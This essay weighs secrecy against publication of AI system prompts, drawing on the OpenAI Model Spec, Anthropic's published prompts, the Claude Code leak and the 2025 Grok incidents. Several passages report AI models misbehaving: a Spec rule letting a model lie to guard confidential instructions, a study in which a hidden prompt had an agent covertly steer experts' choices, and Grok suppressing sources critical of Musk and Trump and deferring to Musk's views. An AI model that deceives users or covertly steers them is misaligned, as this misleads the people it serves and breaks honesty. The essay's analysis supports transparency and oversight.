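# System prompts: trade secrets or public disclosures?

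## What a system prompt is and who publishes one

A system prompt is text that a company places before a user's message to tell an AI model how to behave. Users usually do not see it. It may be one sentence or many pages long. It typically gives the model a name and a role, sets a tone, lists subjects to avoid, and supplies facts the model could not have learned in training, such as today's date. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and xAI, which makes Grok, publish some of their system prompts. Most large AI companies publish none, and at least one company has gone to court to protect its own.

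### From question to answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues text. Training fixes the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine which words it is likely to produce next. The weights stay the same for every customer until the company releases a new version, but the input text changes from one conversation to the next. When someone types a question, the product's software assembles one document, which typically contains the system prompt, descriptions of any tools the model can use (such as web search), the conversation so far and, at the end, the new question. The software splits this document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a likely next token, the software adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

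Only labels separate instructions from ordinary text in that document. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains its models on conversations in which every message has a role, and the role determines which instruction takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI (2025) gives the order in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Fixed rules that come only from the Spec have the highest authority, followed by system messages, which only OpenAI can write, then messages from the company whose application is running, and then the user's messages. Text that a tool returns, such as the contents of a web page, has no authority by default.

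The developer is usually the company that trains a model, and the deployer is the company that builds a product on it. OpenAI instead uses "developer" for a customer who builds an application on its model. *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, in the newsletter Interconnects, noted that the company had renamed "system" prompts "developer" prompts in its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. The deployer's standing instructions are a system prompt, whatever label the API gives them.

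A system prompt can change a chatbot's advice substantially. Suppose someone asks two chatbots built on the same model: "My washing machine is four years old and leaks at the door. Should I repair it or buy a new one?" A consumer-advice charity runs the first, with the system prompt: "You help people get the most use out of what they own. Suggest the cheapest safe fix first." An appliance shop called Brightwell runs the second, with the system prompt: "You are Brightwell's shopping assistant. If a customer's machine is more than three years old, mention our trade-in offer. Do not recommend outside repairers."

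On the charity's site, the answer would probably be that the rubber door seal is the likely cause, that the user should clean it and check it for tears, and that a new seal costs far less than a new machine. On Brightwell's site, the answer might be that the seal could be at fault, followed by the trade-in offer and a question about what size of drum the customer needs. Every sentence in both replies could be true. The model weights and the question are the same on both sites, but Brightwell's customer cannot tell from the reply that an instruction put the trade-in offer there.

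OpenAI regards such instructions as legitimate. In one of the Spec's examples, a store tells its assistant not to mention other stores and to steer customers toward its own goods, and the approved reply to a question about a competitor's product follows those instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a fairly small set of hard rules that neither deployers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. However, the Spec is a statement of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges in it that its production models do not yet fully match it.

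### Who writes the prompt

In ChatGPT, the Claude apps and Grok, the company that trained the model also runs the product and writes the system prompt. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says that it sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

Many companies build chatbots on another developer's model. A bank, for example, can pay OpenAI or Anthropic for API access and write its assistant's system prompt itself. The model's developer may then add its own text above the bank's. OpenAI reserves this option in the Spec and notes that its API customers may not know that such messages exist or what they contain. A deployer, like its users, may therefore be unable to read its product's full instructions.

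In a third arrangement, the developer releases the model's weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and set the system prompt or leave it blank. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, recorded in July 2025 that Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI released the weights of their leading models, but that none of the three disclosed the system prompt for its own hosted service. People who use DeepSeek's website, like ChatGPT users, therefore aren't told what instructions the model has been given, even though they can download the model for free.

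### Who publishes

The Future of Life Institute's later indicator sheet, from November 2025, covers eight developers, of which only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts. The Institute recorded no transparency on system prompts for frontier systems, meaning the companies' most capable models, at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) and Alibaba. The sheet leaves out the banks, shops and clinics that write prompts for models they rent.

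Anthropic has the longest record of publishing system prompts. It shared the full prompt for Claude 3 as a one-off in March 2024. In August 2024 it began regularly publishing the prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, with a commitment to log changes, and it was still doing so in late 2026. The programmer Simon Willison found in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that Anthropic had given each model its own page, with earlier versions alongside the current one. For example, the page for Claude Haiku 4.5 holds the original October 2025 prompt and a January 2026 revision. Willison also keeps a public archive of these prompts that lets readers compare any version with the one before it.

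Anthropic's published prompts leave out a lot. They do not apply to the API, so they don't cover products that other companies build on Claude. They also don't cover Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, or Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. These omissions matter because Anthropic rewrites its prompts heavily between model generations. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, explained the cut by saying that the newest models "want a smaller system prompt." The lines Anthropic removed are not public.

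Even for the Claude apps, the published text is only part of what reaches the model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of the page for a model released in September 2026, presents the text as the "core" system prompt. Willison reported that Anthropic adds further blocks after this core, depending on which features a user has switched on. They cover memory, web search and citation, file creation, and a tool that lets Claude end a conversation. None of them appears on the page. His evidence is Claude's own description of its input, and a model can be wrong about that. But the published prompt also suggests that the model receives additional text, since it names six reminders that Anthropic may send during a conversation when an automatic classifier flags something or another condition is met.

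The blocks missing from the published prompts can mislead readers, as the tool for ending conversations shows. The published prompt for the previous model, Claude Fable 5, included an instruction to give an abusive user one warning before ending the chat. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 has no such passage, and an automated summary in Willison's archive listed the procedure as replaced. A reader comparing the two versions would conclude that Anthropic had dropped its rules on ending a conversation. If Claude's description is right, such rules are still in force in a block that Anthropic does not publish.

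xAI began publishing in May 2025, after an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt caused a public scandal. It posts the text in a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, under a license that allows inspection and reuse. By the Institute's count in November 2025, the repository held prompts for Grok 4 on xAI's own site and on the social network X, for Grok 3, for the feature that explains posts on X, and for the Grok account that replies to users there. It also held the text that xAI inserts ahead of other companies' prompts when they rent Grok through the API. That last item is the layer that OpenAI's customers may never see, so in this respect xAI discloses more than Anthropic does.

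In a post that Willison highlighted in 2025, xAI said it was publishing Grok's system prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. But Willison reported that the repository's published history omitted a sentence xAI had blamed for a run of offensive replies, and he faulted the company for having staff update the repository by hand. The repository, *grok-prompts*, was still public about a year after its creation, according to the code index SourcePulse, which describes the files as templates.

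OpenAI publishes its Model Spec instead of its prompts. In the Spec, the company promises to be transparent about the important rules behind its models' behavior, primarily through this document, and to disclose more when it adapts that behavior in significant ways, such as through system messages. OpenAI decides which adaptations are significant. The promise is one of its "red-line principles" and covers only its own consumer products. OpenAI encourages API customers to do the same but doesn't require it. OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red-line principles unchanged. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave in general, but not the specific instructions ChatGPT receives on a given day.

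### What a model may say about its own prompt

A company that keeps its prompt private still has to decide how the model should respond when a user asks about it. A false answer would protect the prompt but deceive the company's customers.

In October 2025, OpenAI had a rule against its models revealing privileged information. A model may normally share some facts from its instructions, such as its identity, capabilities, tools and knowledge cutoff date. The wording and full details of the prompt stay private by default, as does any paraphrase close enough to let someone reconstruct them. OpenAI compares the prompt to a customer-service agent's training manual, which the agent uses to answer questions but does not hand over or even mention.

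The model should neither confirm nor deny that it has confidential instructions, unless someone with the authority to allow it has done so. In one example, a system message bans the word "delve," and a user asks whether the instructions contain that word. Answering "no" would be a lie and "yes" would reveal a confidential instruction, so OpenAI wants the model to say that it cannot help with that.

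Under the same rule, when a hidden instruction materially changes an answer, the model should not apply it quietly in a way that misleads the user. OpenAI gives the example of a deployer that allows only metric units and a user who asks for the distance to the sun in miles. In the approved reply, the model says that it cannot answer in miles and gives the figure in kilometers. Giving only the figure in kilometers counts as a violation. The model need not mention that an instruction is responsible, and this duty does not apply if the deployer has explicitly marked the instruction as confidential, as Brightwell could do with its line about outside repairers.

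OpenAI also lets the model lie as a last resort when even a refusal would disclose the content. The model may do so only when strictly necessary to protect instructions that their author has explicitly designated as confidential, or when the user is clearly acting in bad faith to trick it into revealing them. OpenAI justifies keeping some text private partly on safety grounds, since a detailed policy that forbids dangerous information can itself contain that information. In the same passage, it encourages its API customers to share their own policies publicly.

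Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct it wants from the model, also lets Claude decline to share a system prompt. But its standard of honesty is stricter than OpenAI's, and Claude should basically never lie to the people it talks to. A deployer can therefore have Claude keep the prompt confidential, but Claude would break that standard by flatly denying that one exists. The practical difference is narrow and arises mainly when a user asks directly. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should preferably neither confirm nor deny that a prompt exists, but it may lie in rare cases.

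All of these rules presuppose that whoever writes a prompt also decides who may read it. Anthropic published the core of its consumer prompt but withheld the blocks for tools. Brightwell, which rents a model, could withhold its whole prompt without giving its customers a reason. Trade-secret law may reinforce the choice to withhold a prompt, if prompts qualify for protection. A duty to publish would override that choice, and a duty to show the text only to a regulator would override it in part. The dispute is over who should be able to read these instructions, and whether the company that wrote them should decide.

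## The case for keeping system prompts secret

When Anthropic began publishing its system prompts in August 2024, the industry typically regarded them as trade secrets, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce*. TechCrunch's *Anthropic publishes the 'system prompts' that make Claude tick* (2024) suggested that companies may keep prompts secret for competitive reasons and to stop people from getting around the rules. Defenders of secrecy can also argue that prompts may contain confidential business information, and that a duty to publish could change what companies write in them.

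### The cost of writing a prompt

OpenEvidence made the fullest commercial argument for keeping system prompts secret in a lawsuit. The company runs an AI service that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Montreal competitor, and one of Pathway's founders, alleging that they had tried to obtain its system prompt.

To win, OpenEvidence (2025) had to show that its prompt was worth protecting. It argued that a company writes a prompt after studying its market, its users and the gaps in rival products, then refines it through trial and error. It called its own prompt "the intellectual distillation of years of its investment, experimentation, and competitive insights" and said that only a handful of employees could read it. It argued that a rival with the text could skip years of work and millions of dollars in research, and that companies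 have little incentive to pay for such work if anyone can take the result. It also cited the defendants' alleged conduct as proof of the prompt's value, since they had allegedly gone as far as impersonating a doctor to get access.

The argument for secrecy is strongest when a prompt takes far more work to write than to copy. Suppose a firm spends six months on an assistant for tax questions, tests every draft on thousands of cases, and ends up with four pages of instructions. If they were public, a competitor using the same model could paste them into its own product and have a similar assistant that afternoon.

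But the copy works that well only if the competitor also has the same model, tools and data. In the same complaint, OpenEvidence credited its success to a live feed of new medical research, a model trained specifically for medicine, a content partnership with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and its staff. It described the prompt as "among the ingredients" of the platform. It also repeatedly called the prompt "code," which makes written instructions sound more like a program than they are. It alleged that Pathway had obtained any of the text only "on information and belief," the legal phrase for a claim that a party cannot yet prove. The complaint is therefore good evidence of what a company believes its prompt is worth, but not of how much a copied prompt helps a rival.

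The best reply to the investment argument is that Microsoft published its own prompts. In May 2025 the team behind its code editor, VS Code, announced that it would open-source Copilot Chat, the editor's AI assistant. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) gave as one reason that better models had reduced the need for "secret sauce" prompting. The team released the code the next month, including the system prompts, under a license that lets anyone reuse it. It also planned to release its tools for testing prompts, because a model's answers vary between runs, which makes changes to a prompt hard to evaluate. The tests a company uses to decide how to change its prompt may be more valuable than the prompt itself, and it could keep them secret while publishing the prompt.

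Prompts also go out of date quickly, which shortens the period in which secrecy is useful. Shihipar described three stages, according to The Decoder. Early models needed short prompts with many examples and strict prohibitions, and later ones could use much longer prompts. In the latest stage, which includes Anthropic's 80 percent cut to Claude Code's prompt, examples tend to constrain the model. A rival that copied a long prompt written for last year's model could end up with a worse product. Still, a head start of a few months can be valuable in a fast-moving market, and finding out what to delete from a prompt also takes investment in testing.

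### Rules as a guide to evasion

Someone who knows a rule's exact wording can look for cases its author overlooked. For example, if a shop's system prompt tells its assistant to approve refunds under $200 automatically and send larger ones to a human, publishing the prompt would lead to many claims for just under $200.

Security researchers have a broader version of this worry. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, who was concerned that the leak could reveal nonpublic details of how Anthropic's systems work. He said these details could help sophisticated attackers understand how the company deploys its models and try to work around the safeguards. Paz was talking about some 500,000 lines of code, which contain far more than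 a prompt does.

A company can often write a rule that is hard to evade even for people who have read it. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, in a passage Willison reprinted, forbids the model to reproduce song lyrics and tells it to keep declining reworded versions of a request it has refused. Old songs are allowed, but Claude must judge a song's date from its own knowledge rather than the user's word. Unlike the $200 threshold, this rule does not depend on anything the user can assert. The same prompt also weakens OpenAI's argument that a policy against dangerous information may itself contain that information. Its passage on illegal drugs contains no dosing information, yet it tells Claude to refuse to give instructions for making or dosing them and to name three harm-reduction websites.

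Willison also tested a published rule. In its example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the prompt tells Claude to recognize Sonic and decline to draw him. Willison made the same request, and Claude declined and offered a skateboarding axolotl, much as in the example. The rule still worked after publication, but this was one attempt with a request that the prompt already answers, so it doesn't show how the rule would hold up against someone determined to break it.

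Openness can also help defenders. The VS Code team cited growing attacks on AI developer tools as a reason to open its code, because outside contributors had long helped it find and fix security flaws quickly. The comparison with prompts is imperfect because a programmer can close a hole in ordinary software for good, whereas a language model may follow a corrected instruction in most conversations and ignore it in a few. The risk of abuse justifies withholding particular lines, such as thresholds and fraud checks, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a whole prompt, most of which concerns tone, format and subject matter.

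### Customers, partners and unreleased products

Some prompts contain facts that any business would keep to itself. Brightwell, the imaginary appliance shop, might tell its assistant in early November not to mention a sale that starts on Black Friday. If the shop had to publish each prompt change the same day, competitors would learn of the sale weeks early.

A system prompt that explained an unreleased feature to the model would reveal a company's plans if it leaked, as Claude Code's source code did. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the files contained dozens of switches for features that Anthropic appeared to have built but not yet released. One would let the tool keep working while the user was idle, and another would let it review a finished session for lessons. Outside developers had already worked out much of how Claude Code operated,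 and Axios judged that the new information was the roadmap. Nolan reported that the code also contained further evidence of an unreleased model.

Outsiders can already draw conclusions about a company's affairs from its published prompts. The lyrics rule appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. His archive checks for new prompts every day and has a model summarize each change and pick out anything that suggests a new policy or product direction. A competitor could easily do the same.

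The usual way to protect a confidential name is to remove it. Companies that publish prompts already leave gaps for software to fill in. Anthropic's text has a placeholder for the current date, and xAI stores its Grok prompts in Jinja, a template language. A customer's name or a launch date could go in such a gap, and readers would still see the instruction around it. This does not work when the instruction itself is the secret. If a manufacturer paid Brightwell to have the assistant recommend its machines first, removing the manufacturer's name would protect very little, and shoppers would have more reason to read that line than any other in the prompt.

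### Candor and speed

A duty to publish might also make prompts worse. Prompts are now working documents, so the people who write them can be blunt. If the law made every line public, lawyers and press officers would want to review it first. An instruction to stop flattering users could read as an admission that the model had been flattering them. An urgent correction might wait days for approval.

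The company could also move the instruction out of the prompt and into training. A developer can train a model on many examples of brief answers instead of telling it to be brief. There is then no document to publish, leak or compare with last month's version. If many developers responded this way, the public would know less about how chatbots work than it does now.

This is a forecast, and voluntary publication provides only indirect evidence about it. Anthropic's published prompts are not notably bland. The one for Fable 5.1 tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly" because they come across as disingenuous, which publicly acknowledges a habit that users complain about. According to an automated summary in Willison's archive, Anthropic also dropped explicit rules against encouraging dependency, such as a ban on inviting users to continue the conversation. A company writing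 mainly for appearances would probably have kept those rules. However, outsiders cannot see what Anthropic decided not to write, and a rule removed from the published text may survive in an unpublished block, as the rules on ending conversations apparently did.

Publication has not stopped Anthropic from revising its prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed four updates to the prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and one each for five other Claude models. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have made more changes if the prompts had been secret.

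The most serious part of the argument is that companies would move instructions from prompts into training, but this would be hard to detect. Anthropic shortened Claude Code's prompt without any duty to publish it, so shorter prompts after a new law would not prove that companies were hiding their instructions. Training is also a slow and expensive way to make a change that one sentence in a prompt could make, and a business that rents its model usually has much less control over training than the developer does, so Brightwell would probably leave its trade-in offer in the prompt. A developer that trains its own models could still move instructions into training, although a disclosure duty could also cover the documents that guide training, and OpenAI and Anthropic already publish versions of those.

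### What happened to the companies that publish

If the arguments from investment and abuse held for prompts in general, Anthropic and xAI might have suffered visible damage by now. There appears to be no publicly documented case of a rival copying either company's published prompts, of either company losing customers or revenue because of publication, or of publication leading to more abuse.

The visible effects of publishing system prompts have been modest and mostly favorable. Anthropic's first release earned it good publicity, including VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts, winning praise for transparency*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* raised the question of whether competitors such as OpenAI would be as open, which OpenAI had not been more than a year later. Developers had made 358 forks of xAI's prompt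 repository by October 2025. A fork is a copy under another user's account and takes one click to make, so the number is a better measure of curiosity than of commercial use.

Anthropic's revenue also grew 45 percent in three months, to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He considered that disappointing and thought Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI, which publishes no prompts. But he attributed this to the quality of the two companies' models, seasonal demand and the way Anthropic retains customers' data.

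None of this is strong evidence that publication is harmless. A rival's own prompt is probably secret, so the public wouldn't see any passages it copied from Claude's. Nobody appears to have published figures comparing abuse before and after publication, and without them a moderate increase would go unnoticed. The revenue figure is weak evidence either way, because so much else affects revenue.

The companies also chose what to publish. Anthropic publishes only consumer prompts, though sales to businesses are the core of its revenue strategy, according to Axios. It does not publish the prompt for Claude Code, which had won it an edge with developers and businesses, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent*. If a company publishes its least valuable prompts and suffers no harm, that does not show that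 it could safely publish the others.

The leak of March 2026 exposed the more valuable material, and people copied it almost at once. One programmer used AI tools to rewrite the code in other languages, which kept it available after Anthropic demanded its removal, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. GitHub first processed the demand against a network of about 8,100 repositories, but Anthropic narrowed it to one repository and 96 forks, as APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reported, quoting *PC Mag*.

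The documented copying involved leaked source code, not a published prompt, and the reports describe individual developers rather than a competitor that built a product from it. Axios predicted that the leak would not sink Anthropic but would give every competitor a free engineering education. Anthropic has since rewritten the prompt for its newest models, so anyone who copied the instructions in March has an old version.

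Anthropic's behavior may be the most informative evidence, because the company can see usage and abuse data that outsiders cannot. It has kept publishing its consumer prompts for more than two years and has made older versions easier to find, but it has kept the Claude Code prompt private and tried to suppress copies of the code. Apparently it thinks publishing does little harm for the consumer prompts but would do substantial harm for the tool.

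### When the prompt is most of the product

The strength of the investment argument depends on the company. A large developer's main advantage is its model. Even the Claude Code leak did not expose the model's weights, which OODA Loop described as the valuable part of Anthropic's expensive AI systems. Someone who copies the Claude app's prompt would still have to pay Anthropic to use it with the model it was written for. Parts of the prompt would also be useless to a rival, such as the instruction to send people who ask about Anthropic's API to the company's documentation.

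A small deployer may have no such protection. Its competitors can rent the same model at the same price, so the prompt, some data and a well-known name may be what distinguishes its product. If the firm with the tax assistant published its prompt, it could give competitors much of what it had spent six months building. The experience of Anthropic and xAI is almost no guide to this case, because both train their own models.

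Some deployers publish their system prompts. Zed publishes the prompt for the AI agent in its code editor on a page jokingly titled *Leaked Prompts* and promises "no secret sauce." The prompt opens with instructions to be friendly, explain things clearly and give as much detail as the task needs. Most competent competitors could have written these themselves. But the prompt is a small part of Zed's editor. OpenEvidence is closer to the tax firm, although by its own account it also has a specialized model and licensed content.

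A deployer's size alone doesn't settle the matter, since many small deployers have prompts that took almost no work. Brightwell's is three sentences long, and a rival shop could write its own version in five minutes. Publishing it would sacrifice almost no investment, but customers would learn why the assistant keeps bringing up the trade-in offer. The investment argument doesn't justify keeping that from them.

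## The case for requiring publication

Advocates of mandatory publication think that anyone who takes advice from a chatbot should be able to find out what the company asked it to say. Brightwell's customers never see the line about trade-ins in its assistant's system prompt, so they cannot discount the assistant's advice as they would that of a salesman they knew was working on commission.

### Advice from an assistant with private orders

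Most platforms keep their prompts private and instruct their models to conceal them, as Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) reported. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by forecasters who worry about superintelligent AI, makes the fullest case against this practice. In one of its examples, about advertising, someone who feels sad asks ChatGPT for reassurance, and the reply suggests asking a psychiatrist about a particular brand of antidepressant. The forecasters doubted that OpenAI would do anything so blatant, but they would be more confident if they could read its instructions. The suggestion might even be good medical advice, but the user would still want to know whether a drug company had paid for it.

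Expertise may be little protection against this kind of steering. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an October 2026 Anthropic study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyze data with an AI coding agent. They estimated what an advisory program for farms had achieved and recommended whether to expand or end it. The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers set these preferences in a hidden system prompt, which also told the agent to stay honest and to give way if the data clearly pointed the other way.

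The specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so they did not necessarily choose badly. And because none of them knew about the agent's assigned preference, the trial did not test whether telling them would have made a difference.

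Disclosure might not help if people ignore it. The Ash Center at Harvard warns that busy consumers may lack the time or interest to act on new information, that companies may present it in ways few people understand, and that disclosure can take years or decades to make products safer. This is a good objection to expecting every user to study the prompt. Brightwell's three-sentence prompt would fit under the chat window, but a prompt of many pages would not. However, a few attentive readers, such as journalists and consumer groups, could read the long prompts and warn everyone else.

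### One edit, millions of conversations

A change to the system prompt of a popular chatbot affects every new conversation at once, while a dishonest salesman misleads one customer at a time. The AI Futures Project compares this power with Google's over search. It argues that five years earlier, any idea Google suppressed was at a severe disadvantage, and that a chatbot could go further by talking users out of the idea. *AI Transparency*, from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly argues that as AI becomes the default tool for research and writing, whoever controls its values influences how millions of people get information.

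The AI Futures Project and the America First Policy Institute both cite Google's Gemini, whose image generator drew the Founding Fathers as black women and produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers in February 2024. The AI Futures Project attributes this to a line in the prompt that told the model to specify different genders and ethnicities when users had not, and not to reveal the guideline. Google apologized and replaced the model within three weeks. The America First Policy Institute argues that the public found out only because the results clashed with basic historical facts. Answers about tax policy or immigration have no such benchmark, so a similar tilt there could go unnoticed.

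But a reader who had seen Google's line in advance might well have approved of it, since its stated aim was to represent all groups equally. Tech Policy Press argues that an instruction's effect varies with the task, the phrasing, the length of the conversation and the model, so the text alone is a poor guide to what it will do. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to make the model less sycophantic, the model still needed further adjustments.

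Much of the lean may also come from sources other than the system prompt. The America First Policy Institute says that bias can enter through training data and through the people who rate a model's answers. It cites a finding that 23 of 24 language models leaned left on a set of 11 political tests, and that the exception had been deliberately trained to lean right. Publishing every prompt would probably leave most of that lean unexplained, but it would show what a company had added on purpose in its instructions. That information is more limited, but more useful for holding the company responsible.

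### Studies that nobody can repeat

Hidden prompts also hinder research. IDEEAS Lab's *The Hidden Impact of System Prompts in AI Interactions* describes a researcher who uses several AI platforms for analysis. Without the prompts, the researcher cannot properly document the method, explain why the platforms disagree, or reliably repeat the work. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot the same 200 questions about vaccines in March and again in June, and the June answers are more cautious. The company may have changed the model, edited one sentence of the prompt, or done neither, since answers also vary by chance. An archive of dated prompts would let her check whether the prompt had changed.

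Publishing a system prompt would not be enough to reproduce what users see. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 American ChatGPT users ask the same election questions from their own accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The answers depended partly on who was asking, because ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations. Two researchers with the same published prompt could therefore still get different answers.

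A researcher can avoid much of this by using the model through the API and writing her own prompt. The experiment is then easier to repeat, but she is no longer studying the product that the public uses. In an audit of ChatGPT or Grok, the company's prompt is part of what the researcher is measuring, and publishing it would remove one of several unknowns.

### Whose interests the model serves

The most serious worry is that an owner could use a chatbot for private or political ends. The AI Futures Project imagines a future Grok that nudges users toward favorable opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's founder, in ways too subtle to identify. The group's longer-term fear is that a company could instruct a much more powerful system to obey the chief executive even against the system's ethical rules. It would want the public to learn of such an instruction while there was still time to object.

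Publication could also show whether a company acts on its stated values. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) suggests that companies may start writing their values into the prompts of every AI agent their staff use. An inspector could then check whether the corporate responsibility promises on a company's website also appear in its prompts.

Lasser also raises the objection that a company can train the same loyalties into the model. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish their training documents too, but it argues that training suits a long-term plan better than a chief executive's whim. If so, impulsive abuse should appear in prompts first, and three cases involving Grok tested this in 2025.

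### Grok in February and May 2025

In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 had an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." An X user going by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of it, VentureBeat reported. xAI did not yet publish its prompts but left them visible to users, according to Fortune (2025). Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real, and The Decoder (2025) quoted him as saying it was "obviously not in line with our values." He said an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users objected.

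It is unclear how long the instruction was in place. Formal publication might have exposed it a little sooner and would have shown the date of the change. Publication probably would not have deterred the employee, who made the edit even though users could already read the prompt. Of the three episodes, this is the clearest success for openness, because the instruction removed sources from the answers without a visible trace, and users who saw only the answers would have had little reason to suspect it.

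At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to users on X. The change was easy to notice because, for a few hours, Grok answered unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that white people there are the victims of an organized extermination. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gave the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

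xAI said only that the change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic." The best-known version of the wording comes from Grok itself. In that version, Grok was to accept the claim as real and to make sure its replies reflected this even when the question was about something else. The AI Futures Project, which reprinted the text, warned that Grok might have made it up, and noted a theory that the instruction had come through a separate tool instead of the prompt.

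Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that xAI took more than a day to respond to reporters and did not name the person responsible in its statement. Platformer also noted that Musk often shares claims of disproportionate violence against white South Africans. Days later, Grok questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not made clear whether the same change caused this.

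xAI's remedy was its GitHub repository, where it promised that the public could review every change, according to IT-Online. It also promised round-the-clock monitoring and new checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review, because whoever made the May change had got around the existing one, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported.

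If the repository had existed on May 14, it might have made little difference. Someone who bypasses an internal review can also skip posting the new text, unless the software posts it automatically. Users noticed the behavior almost at once without a published prompt. An automatic record would mainly have shown outsiders the exact instruction, which they still know only from the chatbot's own description.

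### Grok in July 2025

By July, xAI was publishing its prompts, and at first the new policy worked as intended, letting people see and argue about a political choice the company had made. On July 4, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly." By that Sunday evening, xAI had added two lines to the public prompt, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a 'politically incorrect' chatbot* (2025). One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and the other told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Reporters covered both lines within two days, and users accused the company of tilting Grok to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025).

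At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated a different part of Grok's software. Over the following hours, the Grok account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the account's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. As in May, the public learned of the problem from the posts.

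Many observers blamed the published lines, and Willison at first guessed that these two instructions were the root of the problem. On July 12, in a statement reprinted in Willison (2025), xAI said instead that the update had accidentally brought back old instructions, and that its experiments on the prompt had identified three lines as the cause. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." The others told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering and to write engaging replies that sounded human. According to xAI, the three lines together led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

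The line about offending people was missing from xAI's repository, as Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, so publication had pointed outsiders to the wrong text. xAI evidently did not blame the published line about politically incorrect claims, since a version of it was still in the Grok 4 prompt in mid-July, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*.

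A complete, automatic record would have included the three lines and might have spared outsiders four days of guessing, but it would have been much less likely to prevent the episode. Two of the lines read like ordinary advice on style, and xAI needed experiments to find out what they did. The prompt may also have been only part of the cause. Willison quoted the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to a prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. According to Maginative, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model.

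Another problem that month was that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's views when users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and looked for what the company or Musk had said (The Decoder, 2025). A published prompt could not have revealed this behavior in advance, because it came from the model's own inference and not from a hidden instruction. Publication did make the correction public. xAI added a line telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and Willison (2025) linked to the change.

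### Other companies in 2026

No other company appears to have had a comparable scandal over a hidden political instruction in 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because most companies keep their prompts private, and the February instruction became known because users could read the prompt.

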